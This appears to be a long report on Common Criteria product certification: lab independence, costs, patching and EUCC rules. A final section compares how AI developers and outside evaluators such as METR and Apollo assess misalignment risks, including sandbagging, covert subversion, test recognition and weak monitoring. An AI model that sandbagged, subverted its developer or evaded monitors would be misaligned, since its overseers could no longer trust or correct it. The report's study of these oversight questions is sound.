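A 112-bit key consists of two 56-bit halves, and the software did not bind them to each other. An attacker could make the device generate two 56-bit keys. After working out both, the attacker could join them into a known 112-bit key. The device would then export its other keys encrypted under this one, and the attacker could decrypt them all without touching the mesh.

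The evaluators had done nothing wrong within their scope, but banks cared whether one dishonest employee could extract the keys, which depended on the software. Ware's group had foreseen this problem. It recommended a certification of the design, which is all the Common Criteria covers, and an "installation certification" of the equipment in place, including the procedures and management around it.

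### Replies and possible remedies

Supporters of the US scheme had been answering similar criticism for years. A NIAP official argued in the 2000s that people who complained about cost and delay had no firsthand experience of the testing. In response to GAO's report, the laboratory atsec (2006) said that the challenges GAO described could be mitigated and that atsec's own evaluations already dealt with some of them. In GCN (2007), a magazine for government technology managers, NIAP's director Audrey Dale acknowledged industry's frustration and described defending the program as "a full-time effort". These replies mostly concern cost, delay and usefulness, and don't answer the objection that a vendor can pick the most accommodating laboratory.

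Jonathan Shapiro, who had criticized the Windows 2000 certificate, said in the same article that the scheme was sound and no worse than other kinds of inspection, but not cost-effective.

Murdoch and colleagues accept that there were good economic reasons for using commercial laboratories. They want that decision kept under review, but do not ask for a return to government evaluators. Where people other than the system's owner have to rely on a certificate, they suggest that manufacturers should perhaps not be entirely free to choose the laboratory or the type and level of certification. A bank customer disputing a withdrawal is one such person, since the bank may cite the terminal's certificate as evidence. One way to apply this suggestion would be for the certification body to assign the laboratory while the vendor still pays. The laboratory would then have less to gain from pleasing the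 vendor, though it might also have less reason to work quickly or keep its fees low.

The EU's EUCC scheme now requires a company to keep its evaluators separate from the consultants who help vendors prepare, so Applus+ had to split the two teams. A 2024 amendment revised the accreditation requirements to clarify what independence and impartiality mean for a laboratory, according to the Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2024).

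But the EU also allows private companies to issue certificates, so a government no longer always does the second check. Applus+ and atsec each run both laboratories and a certification body. ENISA says the two parts of such a company may share some roles but must have different systems and procedures. *Practical aspects on the implementation of the EUCC State-of-the-Art documents* (Porres, 2024) includes among the points for accreditors' assessors to consider the case of a certification body that outsources work to a laboratory in the same legal entity. Murdoch and colleagues had counted on the government's review to offset the laboratory's conflict of interest. A certifier with the same owner as the laboratory offsets that conflict less, even if both follow their procedures.

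### What an evaluation costs

The vendor and the laboratory agree on the price of an evaluation privately. GAO found that the price varied with the laboratory, the assurance level, the number of features the vendor included and the design of the product. A product with its security functions in a few modules is cheaper to evaluate because the laboratory may not have to examine the rest.

In the 2000s, a NIAP official reported the following figures, based on feedback from US laboratories.

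| Level | Cost of testing | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| EAL2 | $100,000 to $170,000 | 4 to 6 months |
| EAL4 | $300,000 to $750,000 | 1 to 2 years |

The official attributed the time and cost more to the commercial market than to the process itself.

These amounts don't include all of a vendor's spending, which has four parts.

| Part | What it pays for | What is known about its size |
|---|---|---|
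| Laboratory | Examining documents, testing, reporting | The figures above, now about two decades old |
| Certification body | Reviewing the laboratory's work and issuing the certificate | In the EU, free in Spain and a fee in the Netherlands at the "high" level |
| Consultants | Helping to write the Security Target and other evidence | Varies; some vendors hire none |
| Developer's own staff | Writing documents, answering questions, fixing flaws | About six months of preparation on average, according to laboratories that spoke to GAO |

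The vendor's own staff time is easy to overlook. If two employees worked on the documents full time for six months, the vendor would use a full person-year before the laboratory started testing. Large companies have permanent teams for this work. STMicroelectronics, a chip maker that obtained the first EUCC certificate, has a department that manages more than 50 certifications.

The six months also explain why vendors and laboratories disagree about how long an evaluation takes. Vendors count from deciding to seek a certificate to receiving it, while laboratories count from signing the contract to finishing the tests. With preparation included, an EAL4 evaluation in the 2000s could take 18 months to two and a half years. In FCW's *GAO* (2006), Daniel Kent of the network equipment maker Cisco said that products could be obsolete by the time they were approved. Of 18 federal agencies that had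 bought evaluated products, ten told GAO that the products on the list were not the latest versions.

NIAP, a certification body, at first charged vendors nothing for its own review. After its funding fell sharply, it planned to charge for each review, according to its presentation on the Common Criteria Portal.

Few recent figures on the cost of certification are public. ENISA's 2025 guide says that higher assurance levels require more time, documentation and money, but gives no prices. The European Commission's 2026 evaluation reports that the EUCC took 57 months to adopt, but not what it costs to certify a product. The American figures are a poor guide to current prices because of inflation, and because NIAP has since replaced assurance levels with profiles that prescribe the tests. The standard itself has also changed.

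### The paperwork complaint

Critics often say that vendors spend their money on documents instead of security. Some of the evidence a laboratory needs should already exist in any well-run company, while other documents are mainly for the evaluation. The table sorts the main items for the first four levels into these two groups. The division is approximate because developers differ in how much they write down.

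| Level | Probably exists already | Probably written or rewritten for the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | User guides, version labels | Short Security Target, description of the interfaces |
| EAL2 adds | Test results, delivery procedures | Full Security Target, security architecture, basic design in the required form |
| EAL3 adds | Rules for protecting the development site | Proof that the tests cover all the interfaces |
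| EAL4 adds | Source code, development tools | Modular design description |

By this count, the documents written for the evaluation grow faster in detail than in number. Much of the work is also reusable. GAO found that later evaluations could be faster and cheaper if the vendor kept its documents up to date.

A document written for the evaluation can still be useful. Someone who has to explain how every interface enforces the security rules may discover one that doesn't. Officials at six of seven vendors told GAO that evaluations had improved how they developed products. Laboratories said some vendors had adopted the test methods and documentation for their own quality control.

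NIAP officials told GAO that laboratories found software flaws in nearly all evaluated products, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. A NIAP official also said that about 40% of evaluated products had gained new or extended security features. One laboratory found flaws in the documentation of all 90 products it had evaluated. This finding supports the scheme's critics as much as the scheme, because a mistake in a document may make no difference to an attacker.

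All of this evidence comes from people who ran the scheme, worked in it or had paid for it. The average of two or three fixes doesn't show how serious the flaws were, or whether the vendor's own testers would have found them for less money. In GAO's survey, 15 of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products reported benefits, but the most common were help with purchasing decisions and good documentation, neither of which measures security.

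GAO therefore recommended that NIAP consider collecting and publishing figures on findings, flaws and fixes, much like the annual totals suggested in the previous section. NIAP replied that laboratories had the information but had signed non-disclosure agreements with vendors. GAO thought NIAP could publish summary figures without breaking those agreements, and the Department of Defense agreed to the recommendation. GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented, after the Department explained in 2007 that NIAP had a constrained budget and was concentrating on redesigning its oversight and introducing fees.

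Two decades later, the employers' federation BusinessEurope is asking for similar evidence in Europe. Its *Cybersecurity Act II Position Paper* (2026) calls for ENISA's performance to be judged partly by how many companies use its schemes and whether cybersecurity improves in practice.

### Small firms and open-source projects

Most of the cost of an evaluation does not depend on how many copies the vendor sells. A $100,000 laboratory fee comes to $2 per unit for a company that sells 50,000 units, but $2,000 per unit for one that sells 50. The smaller company may also need to hire a consultant for work that a larger rival's certification department does routinely.

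BusinessEurope wants certification to stay voluntary in the EU, partly so that small firms can go without it. But buyers can make it compulsory in practice. From July 2002, US policy required evaluated products for new purchases in national security systems, with some exceptions, so a firm that could not afford an evaluation was largely shut out of that market. Roland Atoui, who founded the French laboratory Red Alert Labs, told ENISA that certification should not remain "a privilege for a few flagship projects". He argues that without automation, which his company sells, certification will stay slow and expensive.

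An open-source project may also have no company behind it to sign the contract, pay the laboratory and answer questions for a year. Under the EUCC, the certificate holder must monitor vulnerabilities and keep records and a sample of the product for at least five years after the certificate is withdrawn. Volunteers may be unable to promise this, so a company that sells or uses the software would probably have to sponsor the evaluation.

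The scoring of attacks may also count against open-source projects. Anyone can read their code, so an attack that relies on it earns no points for knowledge of the product and is rated as easier, while a closed product with the same flaw might pass. This is a reasonable measure of the attacker's effort, but it doesn't account for other flaws that outsiders may have found and fixed by reading the code.

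### Britain's decision to stop

Britain stopped issuing certificates on 1 October 2019. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which ran the British scheme, had reviewed its assurance services and concluded that running a national certification scheme was no longer an appropriate use of its resources.

The NCSC thought product evaluations were losing relevance because evaluating individual products is only one contribution to good security. Good security, it wrote, requires sound product development, well-designed systems, awareness of what is happening on them and a quick response to threats. It saw the weak British demand for certification as a sign of this decline.

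The NCSC did not accuse laboratories of poor work or describe the certificates as worthless. Britain still helps to write collaborative profiles and the underlying standards. Leaving had fairly few drawbacks, because a British developer can obtain a certificate abroad that Britain will accept. The same arrangement may have contributed to the weak demand for the British scheme.

The Swedish defense agency that issues certificates under the international arrangement told ENISA that it has no plans to issue them under the EUCC. It will instead supervise private certification bodies, and atsec has already set one up in Sweden.

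## Keeping a certificate true after products and attacks change

A vendor may have to pay for part of an evaluation again whenever the product changes, because a certificate covers one version at one date. Under the rules of the EU scheme, the EUCC, certificate holders promise that products they sell as certified are "strictly identical" to the certified one (European Commission, 2025). Even a small security patch means the product is no longer identical. Attackers also improve, so a product that never changes can become easier to break, as ROCA and EUCLEAK showed.

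### Certified or patched

Suppose someone publishes a flaw in the clinic records server and the developer releases a patch. The clinic can keep the certified version, with a flaw that attackers know about, or install the patch and run software that no laboratory has examined and that may contain a new mistake. ISO/IEC's *1st DTS 9569 Patch Management* (2022), a draft extension to the Common Criteria, explains that cost and delay often keep developers from having patched versions re-evaluated. Each customer then has to weigh the two risks alone.

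Government rules can encourage fast patching in general but restrict it for some products. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB (2025), tells public bodies to install critical patches preferably within two days, but forbids them to patch high assurance products until the agency approves the patch. The approval rule isn't specific to the Common Criteria, but it reflects the same worry about unexamined changes.

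For most customers the patch is the better choice. Attackers already know about the old flaw, while any new mistake in the patch may not exist and would still have to be found. Releasing the patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to locate the flaw. In *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products*, an abstract for the 2026 International Common Criteria Conference, officers of Italy's cybersecurity agency warn that attackers can now do this with AI in minutes. A clinic that waits months for a new certificate before installing the patch gives them plenty of time to exploit the flaw.

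Opinion inside the scheme has moved the same way. *From “Certify before Patching” to “Risk and Lifecycle Management”* (2026), an abstract for an ICCC talk by Gabor Hornyak of the chip maker NXP, describes a decade-long shift from "do not patch before your patch is certified" to managing vulnerabilities throughout a product's life.

### Maintenance and re-evaluation

Assurance continuity lets a vendor extend a certificate to an updated version of a product without a fully new certification. CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025) defines the process, and CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) sets the international minimum rules. The developer writes an impact analysis report that lists each change and the evaluation documents it affects. The certification body decides from this report whether the changes are minor or major.

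Minor changes to a certified product go through maintenance, in which the certification body adds the new version to the certificate's listing and publishes a short report. A laboratory takes part only if the developer has changed how it develops or delivers the product. Major changes require re-evaluation, in which the laboratory reuses earlier results that still apply and the certification body issues a new certificate.

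| Change | Usual class |
|---|---|
| New product name | Minor |
| New hardware outside the boundary, with the same interface | Minor |
| New source code in a product certified at EAL1 | Minor |
| Reworded threat or assumption, with the same requirements | Minor |
| Added or removed functional requirement | Major |
| Many small changes with a large combined effect | Major |
| Bug fix | Either |

New source code counts as a minor change at EAL1 because the laboratory never asked for the code, so changing it affects none of the laboratory's evidence. A product can therefore change more freely after a shallow evaluation than after a deep one.

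According to the row on threats, a developer can edit the threat list under maintenance, without a laboratory, as long as the functional requirements stay the same. But dealing properly with a missing threat is more expensive. If the clinic server's developer added the threat of staff reading a neighbor's file and built access controls to counter it, the new requirement would make the change major.

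Even maintenance takes time. Information Security Corporation updated CertAgent/Dhuma, software for issuing digital certificates, from patch level 0.3 to 0.4. The maintenance report from CCEVS, the US scheme that NIAP runs, lists guidance for the new version dated 3 January 2025 and an impact analysis dated 7 March, nine weeks later. The scheme then needed more time to review the analysis.

The 2021 rules normally allowed maintenance for two years after certification. A later version, CCDB's *保証継続* (2024, translated by Japan's certification body), allows maintenance until the certificate expires. It still requires re-evaluation once minor changes add up to a major one.

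*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462*, in force since 29 December 2025, added similar definitions to the EUCC. A change is major if it "may adversely impact" the assurance in the certificate. The preamble gives a fix for an exploitable vulnerability as an example, so the patches customers need most urgently have to go through a laboratory.

### Reassessment and expiry

Maintenance gives no assurance against attacks discovered since the certificate was issued. The holder can request a reassessment to get that assurance. The original laboratory then repeats the vulnerability analysis on the unchanged product, at the same grade but with current knowledge. It may score old attacks again, retest residual vulnerabilities and look for new ones.

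In a reassessment, the laboratory works from the original Security Target, and CCDB allows no change to the security problem. The laboratory can update the methods of attack but cannot add new threats. If thieves had begun stealing clinics' backup disks and the Security Target did not name that threat, the reassessment would not cover it.

Under the international rules, what happens to the certificate depends partly on whether the holder publishes the result.

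| Result | Report published | Report kept private |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Certificate extended | No change |
| Fail | Same expiry date, but the grade actually reached becomes public | Certificate moves to the archive |

A vendor that expects to fail has little reason to ask for a review, and can let the certificate run until it expires. Under the stricter EUCC, a certification body may open a review without a request from the holder, and products that national authorities sample each year can go through the same procedure. If the product fails, the certification body withdraws the certificate, though it may issue a new one with a different scope.

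EUCC certificates last at most five years unless the national authority approves a longer period. A certificate can expire without anyone having found a flaw, and it can still be valid in its fourth year even if no one has checked the product recently.

A Protection Profile can stay certified for as long as it remains in use, so its threat list may have no fixed date for re-examination. The certification body can still review the profile, and the review might cover the threats, because the European Commission requires laboratories to judge whether a profile is "complete, consistent, technically sound and effective" for its intended use. This requirement is broader than the evaluation methodology's four steps for evaluating the security problem.

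### Flaw remediation and patch management

Two families of assurance requirements cover what a developer does after certification. The older one, flaw remediation (ALC_FLR), has three grades. None of the seven assurance levels includes it, so a sponsor who wants it has to add it.

- ALC_FLR.1 requires procedures for tracking reported security flaws, identifying corrections and informing users.
- ALC_FLR.2 adds a way for users to report flaws, and safeguards against corrections that introduce new ones.
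- ALC_FLR.3 adds timely responses and automatic distribution of corrections to registered users.

The laboratory examines these procedures during the evaluation, but not the patches the vendor later makes by following them. Since 2024, the international rules have let a vendor add ALC_FLR to an existing certificate through maintenance, after a laboratory has checked the new procedures.

The newer family, patch management (ALC_PAM), comes from a technical specification that ISO (2023) published in November. ISO/IEC's draft requires ALC_FLR.2 and adds rules for how the developer produces patches. The developer must document when it will release patches, how it will test them and how it will notify users, and must announce an end date for support. Each patch needs a security relevance report that describes the flaws, the changes and their impact. The developer must also update the evaluation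 evidence with each patch, which should make a later re-evaluation faster.

The specification does not cover evaluation of the patched product. The customer gets evidence that the developer has a sound procedure and followed it while a laboratory was observing. That is better than nothing during the months before re-evaluation, but three years later a developer short of staff might skip the tests.

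Practical experience with the patch management method is only starting to appear. A certifier from the German agency BSI and the head of the laboratory secuvera were due to speak about its first applications at the 2026 conference. In their abstract, ICCC's *Using the ISO 9569 Patch Management Methodology in Practice* (2026), they promise "surprises" and ask whether the method is flexible enough for real situations.

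### One patch by four routes

Suppose the developer of the clinic server, which is certified at EAL2, releases the patch ten days after the flaw becomes public. The times below are rough estimates. The maintenance estimate starts from the nine weeks in the CertAgent case, and the re-evaluation estimate starts from the four to six months that a full EAL2 evaluation took in the 2000s.

| Route | Who examines the patch | When the certificate covers it |
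|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Certification body, from the developer's analysis | Three to four months |
| Re-evaluation | Laboratory, then certification body | Three to six months |
| Reassessment | Nobody, because the laboratory attacks the old version | Never |
| Assessed patch management | Developer, under a procedure the laboratory checked earlier | Depends on the scheme; the procedure itself vouches for the patch from day ten |

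Under the EUCC, maintenance would probably not be available, because the patch fixes an exploitable vulnerability. The old version would fail reassessment and might lose its certificate. According to the European Commission, the EUCC accepts patches made under an assessed procedure as a form of assurance continuity, but only if the original certification included that procedure. A developer therefore has to plan for this before the first certificate.

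The clinic can install the patch on day ten whichever route the developer takes, but a hospital whose purchasing rules require a certified version may have to wait months.

### Duties after an EUCC certificate

An applicant for an EUCC certificate must describe how it manages and discloses vulnerabilities, and the public certification report must include as much of this description as the holder can share. National authorities monitor whether holders meet their obligations and whether the assurance in a certificate still holds as threats change. They act on complaints, audits, information from other authorities and their own samples.

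If something is wrong, the certification body may withdraw the certificate, or suspend it while the holder fixes the problem. In either case the holder must immediately stop promoting the product as certified. The certification body reports a withdrawal to the national authority and to ENISA, and the national authority informs the bodies that police the market. If a product carries the scheme's label, the label's QR code links to the certificate's current status, so a clinic could check a server it bought years ago.

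The December 2025 amendment also requires ENISA to publish the Security Target for each certificate. In the same amendment, the European Commission asks that certification reports describe any threats relevant to users that the product does not counter. Certifiers can name these threats in the report, but someone still has to think of them.

Finding every product that contains a newly discovered flaw remains difficult, as Estonia learned with ROCA. The ICCC (2026) conference programme includes a talk by the director of atsec's Italian laboratory on meeting the EUCC's vulnerability duties with software bills of materials, which list a product's components. It also has sessions on monitoring products after certification in Canada and on the growing number of vendors that claim ALC_FLR.

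### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) makes some of this aftercare a legal duty for nearly all products with digital elements. According to NXP's *Cyber Resilience Act CRA Paradigm Shift*, it takes full effect on 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers may not put a product on the market with known, unmitigated vulnerabilities. They must monitor for new ones and supply security updates throughout a support period of at least five years. Older models still on sale must also comply.

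The CRA sorts products by sensitivity. Stoltz (2026), also of NXP, says the legislators intended 90% of products to fall into the default category, which includes hard drives and robot vacuums. Manufacturers can assess these products themselves. More sensitive products need harmonized standards or a third-party assessment, and Stoltz gives Common Criteria certification as the default for the most sensitive ones. CAICT's *European Union* (2025) reports that the Commission published technical descriptions of the sensitive categories on 1 December 2025.

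The two sets of rules could conflict when a certified product needs a patch. After December 2027, a manufacturer that learns of a serious flaw may have to stop selling the certified version, because the flaw is known. It also can't sell the patched version as certified until the certificate covers that version. Assessed patch management looks like the most practical solution, which gives manufacturers a stronger reason to pay for it.

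Companies are already testing how far an EUCC evaluation satisfies the CRA. Pilot studies at the 2026 conference covered electronic travel documents and, in "When EUCC Over-Delivers", the CRA's two "important" classes. The EUCC is based on the EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019, and BusinessEurope's demands in the previous section are part of the debate over a proposed revision of that Act.

### Attacks get easier, with and without AI

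An attack's score measures the effort it requires, which falls as knowledge spreads. The clinic server's flaw scored 12 points when the laboratory found it, which was high enough for the server to pass at EAL2. The table shows the flaw's score in two hypothetical later situations.

| Factor | At certification | With help from a capable AI model | After someone publishes a working attack program |
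|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12** | **7** | **1** |

In the middle column, a proficient person does in a day what took an expert ten days. The total drops below 10, so the server would fail at every level even though nobody has changed or published anything.

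High-grade products can lose more points, because their scores can depend heavily on how long an attack takes. In the earlier illustration based on EUCLEAK, if AI cut the work from more than six months to two weeks, the score would fall from 30 to 13, and the chip would meet only the second-lowest grade. The attacker would still need a probe and physical access to the device, so scores for software would probably drop more.

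Public bodies expect the pace of patching to rise. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, cites the thousands of vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found autonomously in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* (2026). The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Are You Ready For The Patch Wave?* (2026) describes an unprecedented volume of updates, driven increasingly by AI. More patches would mean more product versions that no certificate covers.

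Certification bodies have started to discuss AI's effect on ratings. The head of Italy's certification body was scheduled to lead a conference panel on the subject, and the panel's abstract, ICCC's *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*, lists the "calculation of attack potential" among the things AI is reshaping. Another Italian official argues in ICCC's *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026) that certification should evolve with AI rather than be replaced.

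No certification body appears to have published rating rules for AI-assisted attackers. The EUCC adopted new versions of its rating documents for smart cards and for hardware with security boxes in December 2025, but the amending regulation doesn't mention AI. In May 2026, GlobalPlatform's attack experts were still using the EUCC's smart-card method.

The existing factors could account for some of the change, because evaluators score the time and skill an attack takes, and both fall if the evaluators use AI themselves. But they would need models about as good as the attackers', and the source code they handle is confidential, which may rule out many commercial services. They would also have to agree on how to score expertise. If a layman succeeds only because a model supplied an expert's knowledge, one laboratory might score the attacker as a layman, which adds no points, and another as an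 expert, which adds six.

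## How AI developers' threat models are written and reviewed today

AI developers also write down the threats their own products pose. No standard specifies what a threat description must contain, so each company chooses its own format. Unlike a Security Target, which mostly describes what attackers might do to a product, these documents mostly describe what the product might do to other people, either because someone misuses it or because the model acts against its developer's intentions (misalignment).

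### Where developers state their threats

Developers use three main kinds of document. A safety framework is a company-wide policy that names dangerous capabilities and the precautions required for them. A system card accompanies a new model and reports its test results and safeguards. A risk report argues that the overall risk from a company's models is low. A framework resembles a Protection Profile in that it covers models that don't exist yet, but the company that has to follow it also writes it.

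Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development (R&D), and chemical and biological weapons. In the misalignment section, the actors are Anthropic's own models, mainly Mythos 5 and one identified only as "Model 2". The harm is a catastrophe, either reversible or irreversible. Anthropic lists specific pathways to it and later assesses the risk from each. Much of the section concerns models that work inside the company, where they might, for example, deliberately do slightly worse work across many tasks.

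Anthropic builds its case from eight numbered claims. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", has no counterpart in the Common Criteria, where an author never has to defend the list of threats. Anthropic gives this claim about two pages and gives nine to the first claim, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. But a reviewer who thinks a pathway is missing at least has a stated claim to dispute.

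The misalignment section has no heading for assumptions. Its closest equivalent is a list of four limitations, including that models may hide more ability or recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. Common Criteria would not allow assumptions on these points, because they concern the product's own behavior. Anthropic offers arguments and evidence on them, but its conclusion still depends on being right about them.

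The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For biology, it describes a novice with basic technical training who makes a known weapon with the model's help, but for cyberattacks it describes what the model can do and does not specify an attacker.

A more recent statement comes from OpenAI's plan for one of its outside assessors, Apollo Research, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes. Apollo will assess four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers:

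1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
4. Reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The third claim depends partly on the fourth, because a clean record from the monitors is much weaker evidence if a model can plan subversion without leaving traces in its reasoning.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to misalignment. It describes most levels in a sentence or two, which leaves little room to explain how the capability would lead to harm.

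| Part | Anthropic: misalignment | OpenAI: claims for Apollo | Google DeepMind: weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | The company's own models | The company's own models | People with low to moderate resources |
| Harm | Catastrophe, reversible or not | Loss of control over models; what follows is implicit | Severe harm, without a figure |
| Route | Listed pathways | Stages at which subversion could occur, but no full sequence | Help from the model; later steps missing |
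| Assumptions | Spread among claims and limitations | Implicit | Implicit |

The missing parts matter most when an evaluator tries to test the threat. The evaluator can measure whether an AI model helps a novice follow a laboratory procedure, but to judge whether this leads to an attack, they also need to know what materials the novice has, which steps remain difficult and who might notice. Two evaluators who make different assumptions about these could reach opposite conclusions from the same test.

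### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These are large-scale harms specific to such models. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which has a chapter on safety and security.

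Under that chapter, a company must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also follow a structured process to look for others. For each risk it identifies, it develops scenarios as detailed as the risk requires and uses them in its analysis. It includes the results in a model report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

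The company must normally have independent external evaluators test the model too. It may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. A public call open for 20 business days, for example, is a sufficient search.

The duty to look for further risks concerns what the list contains, which Common Criteria evaluators do not judge. The AI Office can object that a report omits a risk. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model directly or through experts it appoints, and request measures from the provider. A scientific panel set up under the Act can also alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Code asks external evaluators to test the model, not to approve the list.

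California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much third parties were involved. They must also send a state emergency agency summaries of the risks from using models internally.

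California's legislature outlined the threats by defining a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of several listed ways, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a developer doesn't publish its framework, fails to follow it, or makes false statements about these risks. But no agency approves the framework in advance, and a developer may omit a threat that falls outside the definition.

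A company can also meet its legal duties with one document and make wider promises in another. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic had added a weaker "frontier compliance framework" to its main safety policy, with nothing binding on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Readers therefore have to check which document they are reading to know which threats a company has a duty to address.

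### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. Its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's argument that two Claude models were very unlikely to take autonomous actions that led to catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts.

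In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's section on automated R&D that faulted both the evidence and the threat model. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the models. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". It also said the report had overlooked a route to harm by concentrating on models that could fully automate research, because models might speed research up substantially well before that.

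METR still agreed that the risk was very low, relying partly on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. A Common Criteria evaluator in the same position would have to fail the document, whereas METR could tell readers that the conclusion was probably right but the argument was inadequate.

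The next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October and concerned the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check.

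Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their main objections were about the evidence, including whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

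METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The dispute was about where the models stood on a scale that Anthropic had set, and METR thought the August report understated how much AI was speeding up research.

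The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely and include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly how much is missing, but they can't check the estimate. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too.

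METR questioned the evidence in all three reviews from 2026, and in the May review it also clearly objected to the choice of threats. METR itself chose the threat for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The study covered one danger, that AI agents inside a company might start running outside its control. Of METR's projects, this is the closest to a shared Protection Profile, because an outside body assessed several developers against the same threat.

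### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Some of the worst harms may happen before release, while the company uses the model internally. Many risks depend on the company's monitors and procedures as much as on the model. And a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. In Common Criteria terms, Apollo wants the boundary of the evaluation to include the developer's operations.

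Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It reasoned that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so evaluators should see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators must be expert and independent, and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. It is also working, on narrower terms, with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

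EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff have Anthropic equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic has given up the right to veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can still require some redactions. In theory, this is a considerable improvement on the October review, when Anthropic could have blocked publication.

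OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has its own agreement and subject. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work.

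Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms for an outside review. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task).

| Subject | Terms of the Transluce pilot |
|---|---|
| Access | A handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally; raw reasoning; selected tests and records. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides |
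| Payment | None; OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace |
| Staff | OpenAI must approve each person |
| Redaction | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Transluce controls the text but may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Disputes | OpenAI executives, then the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

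Transluce may tell readers which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. The board committee will receive the full version. The ban on results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because those models may be the most capable and Apollo's argument for embedded evaluators depends largely on internal use.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that it declined.

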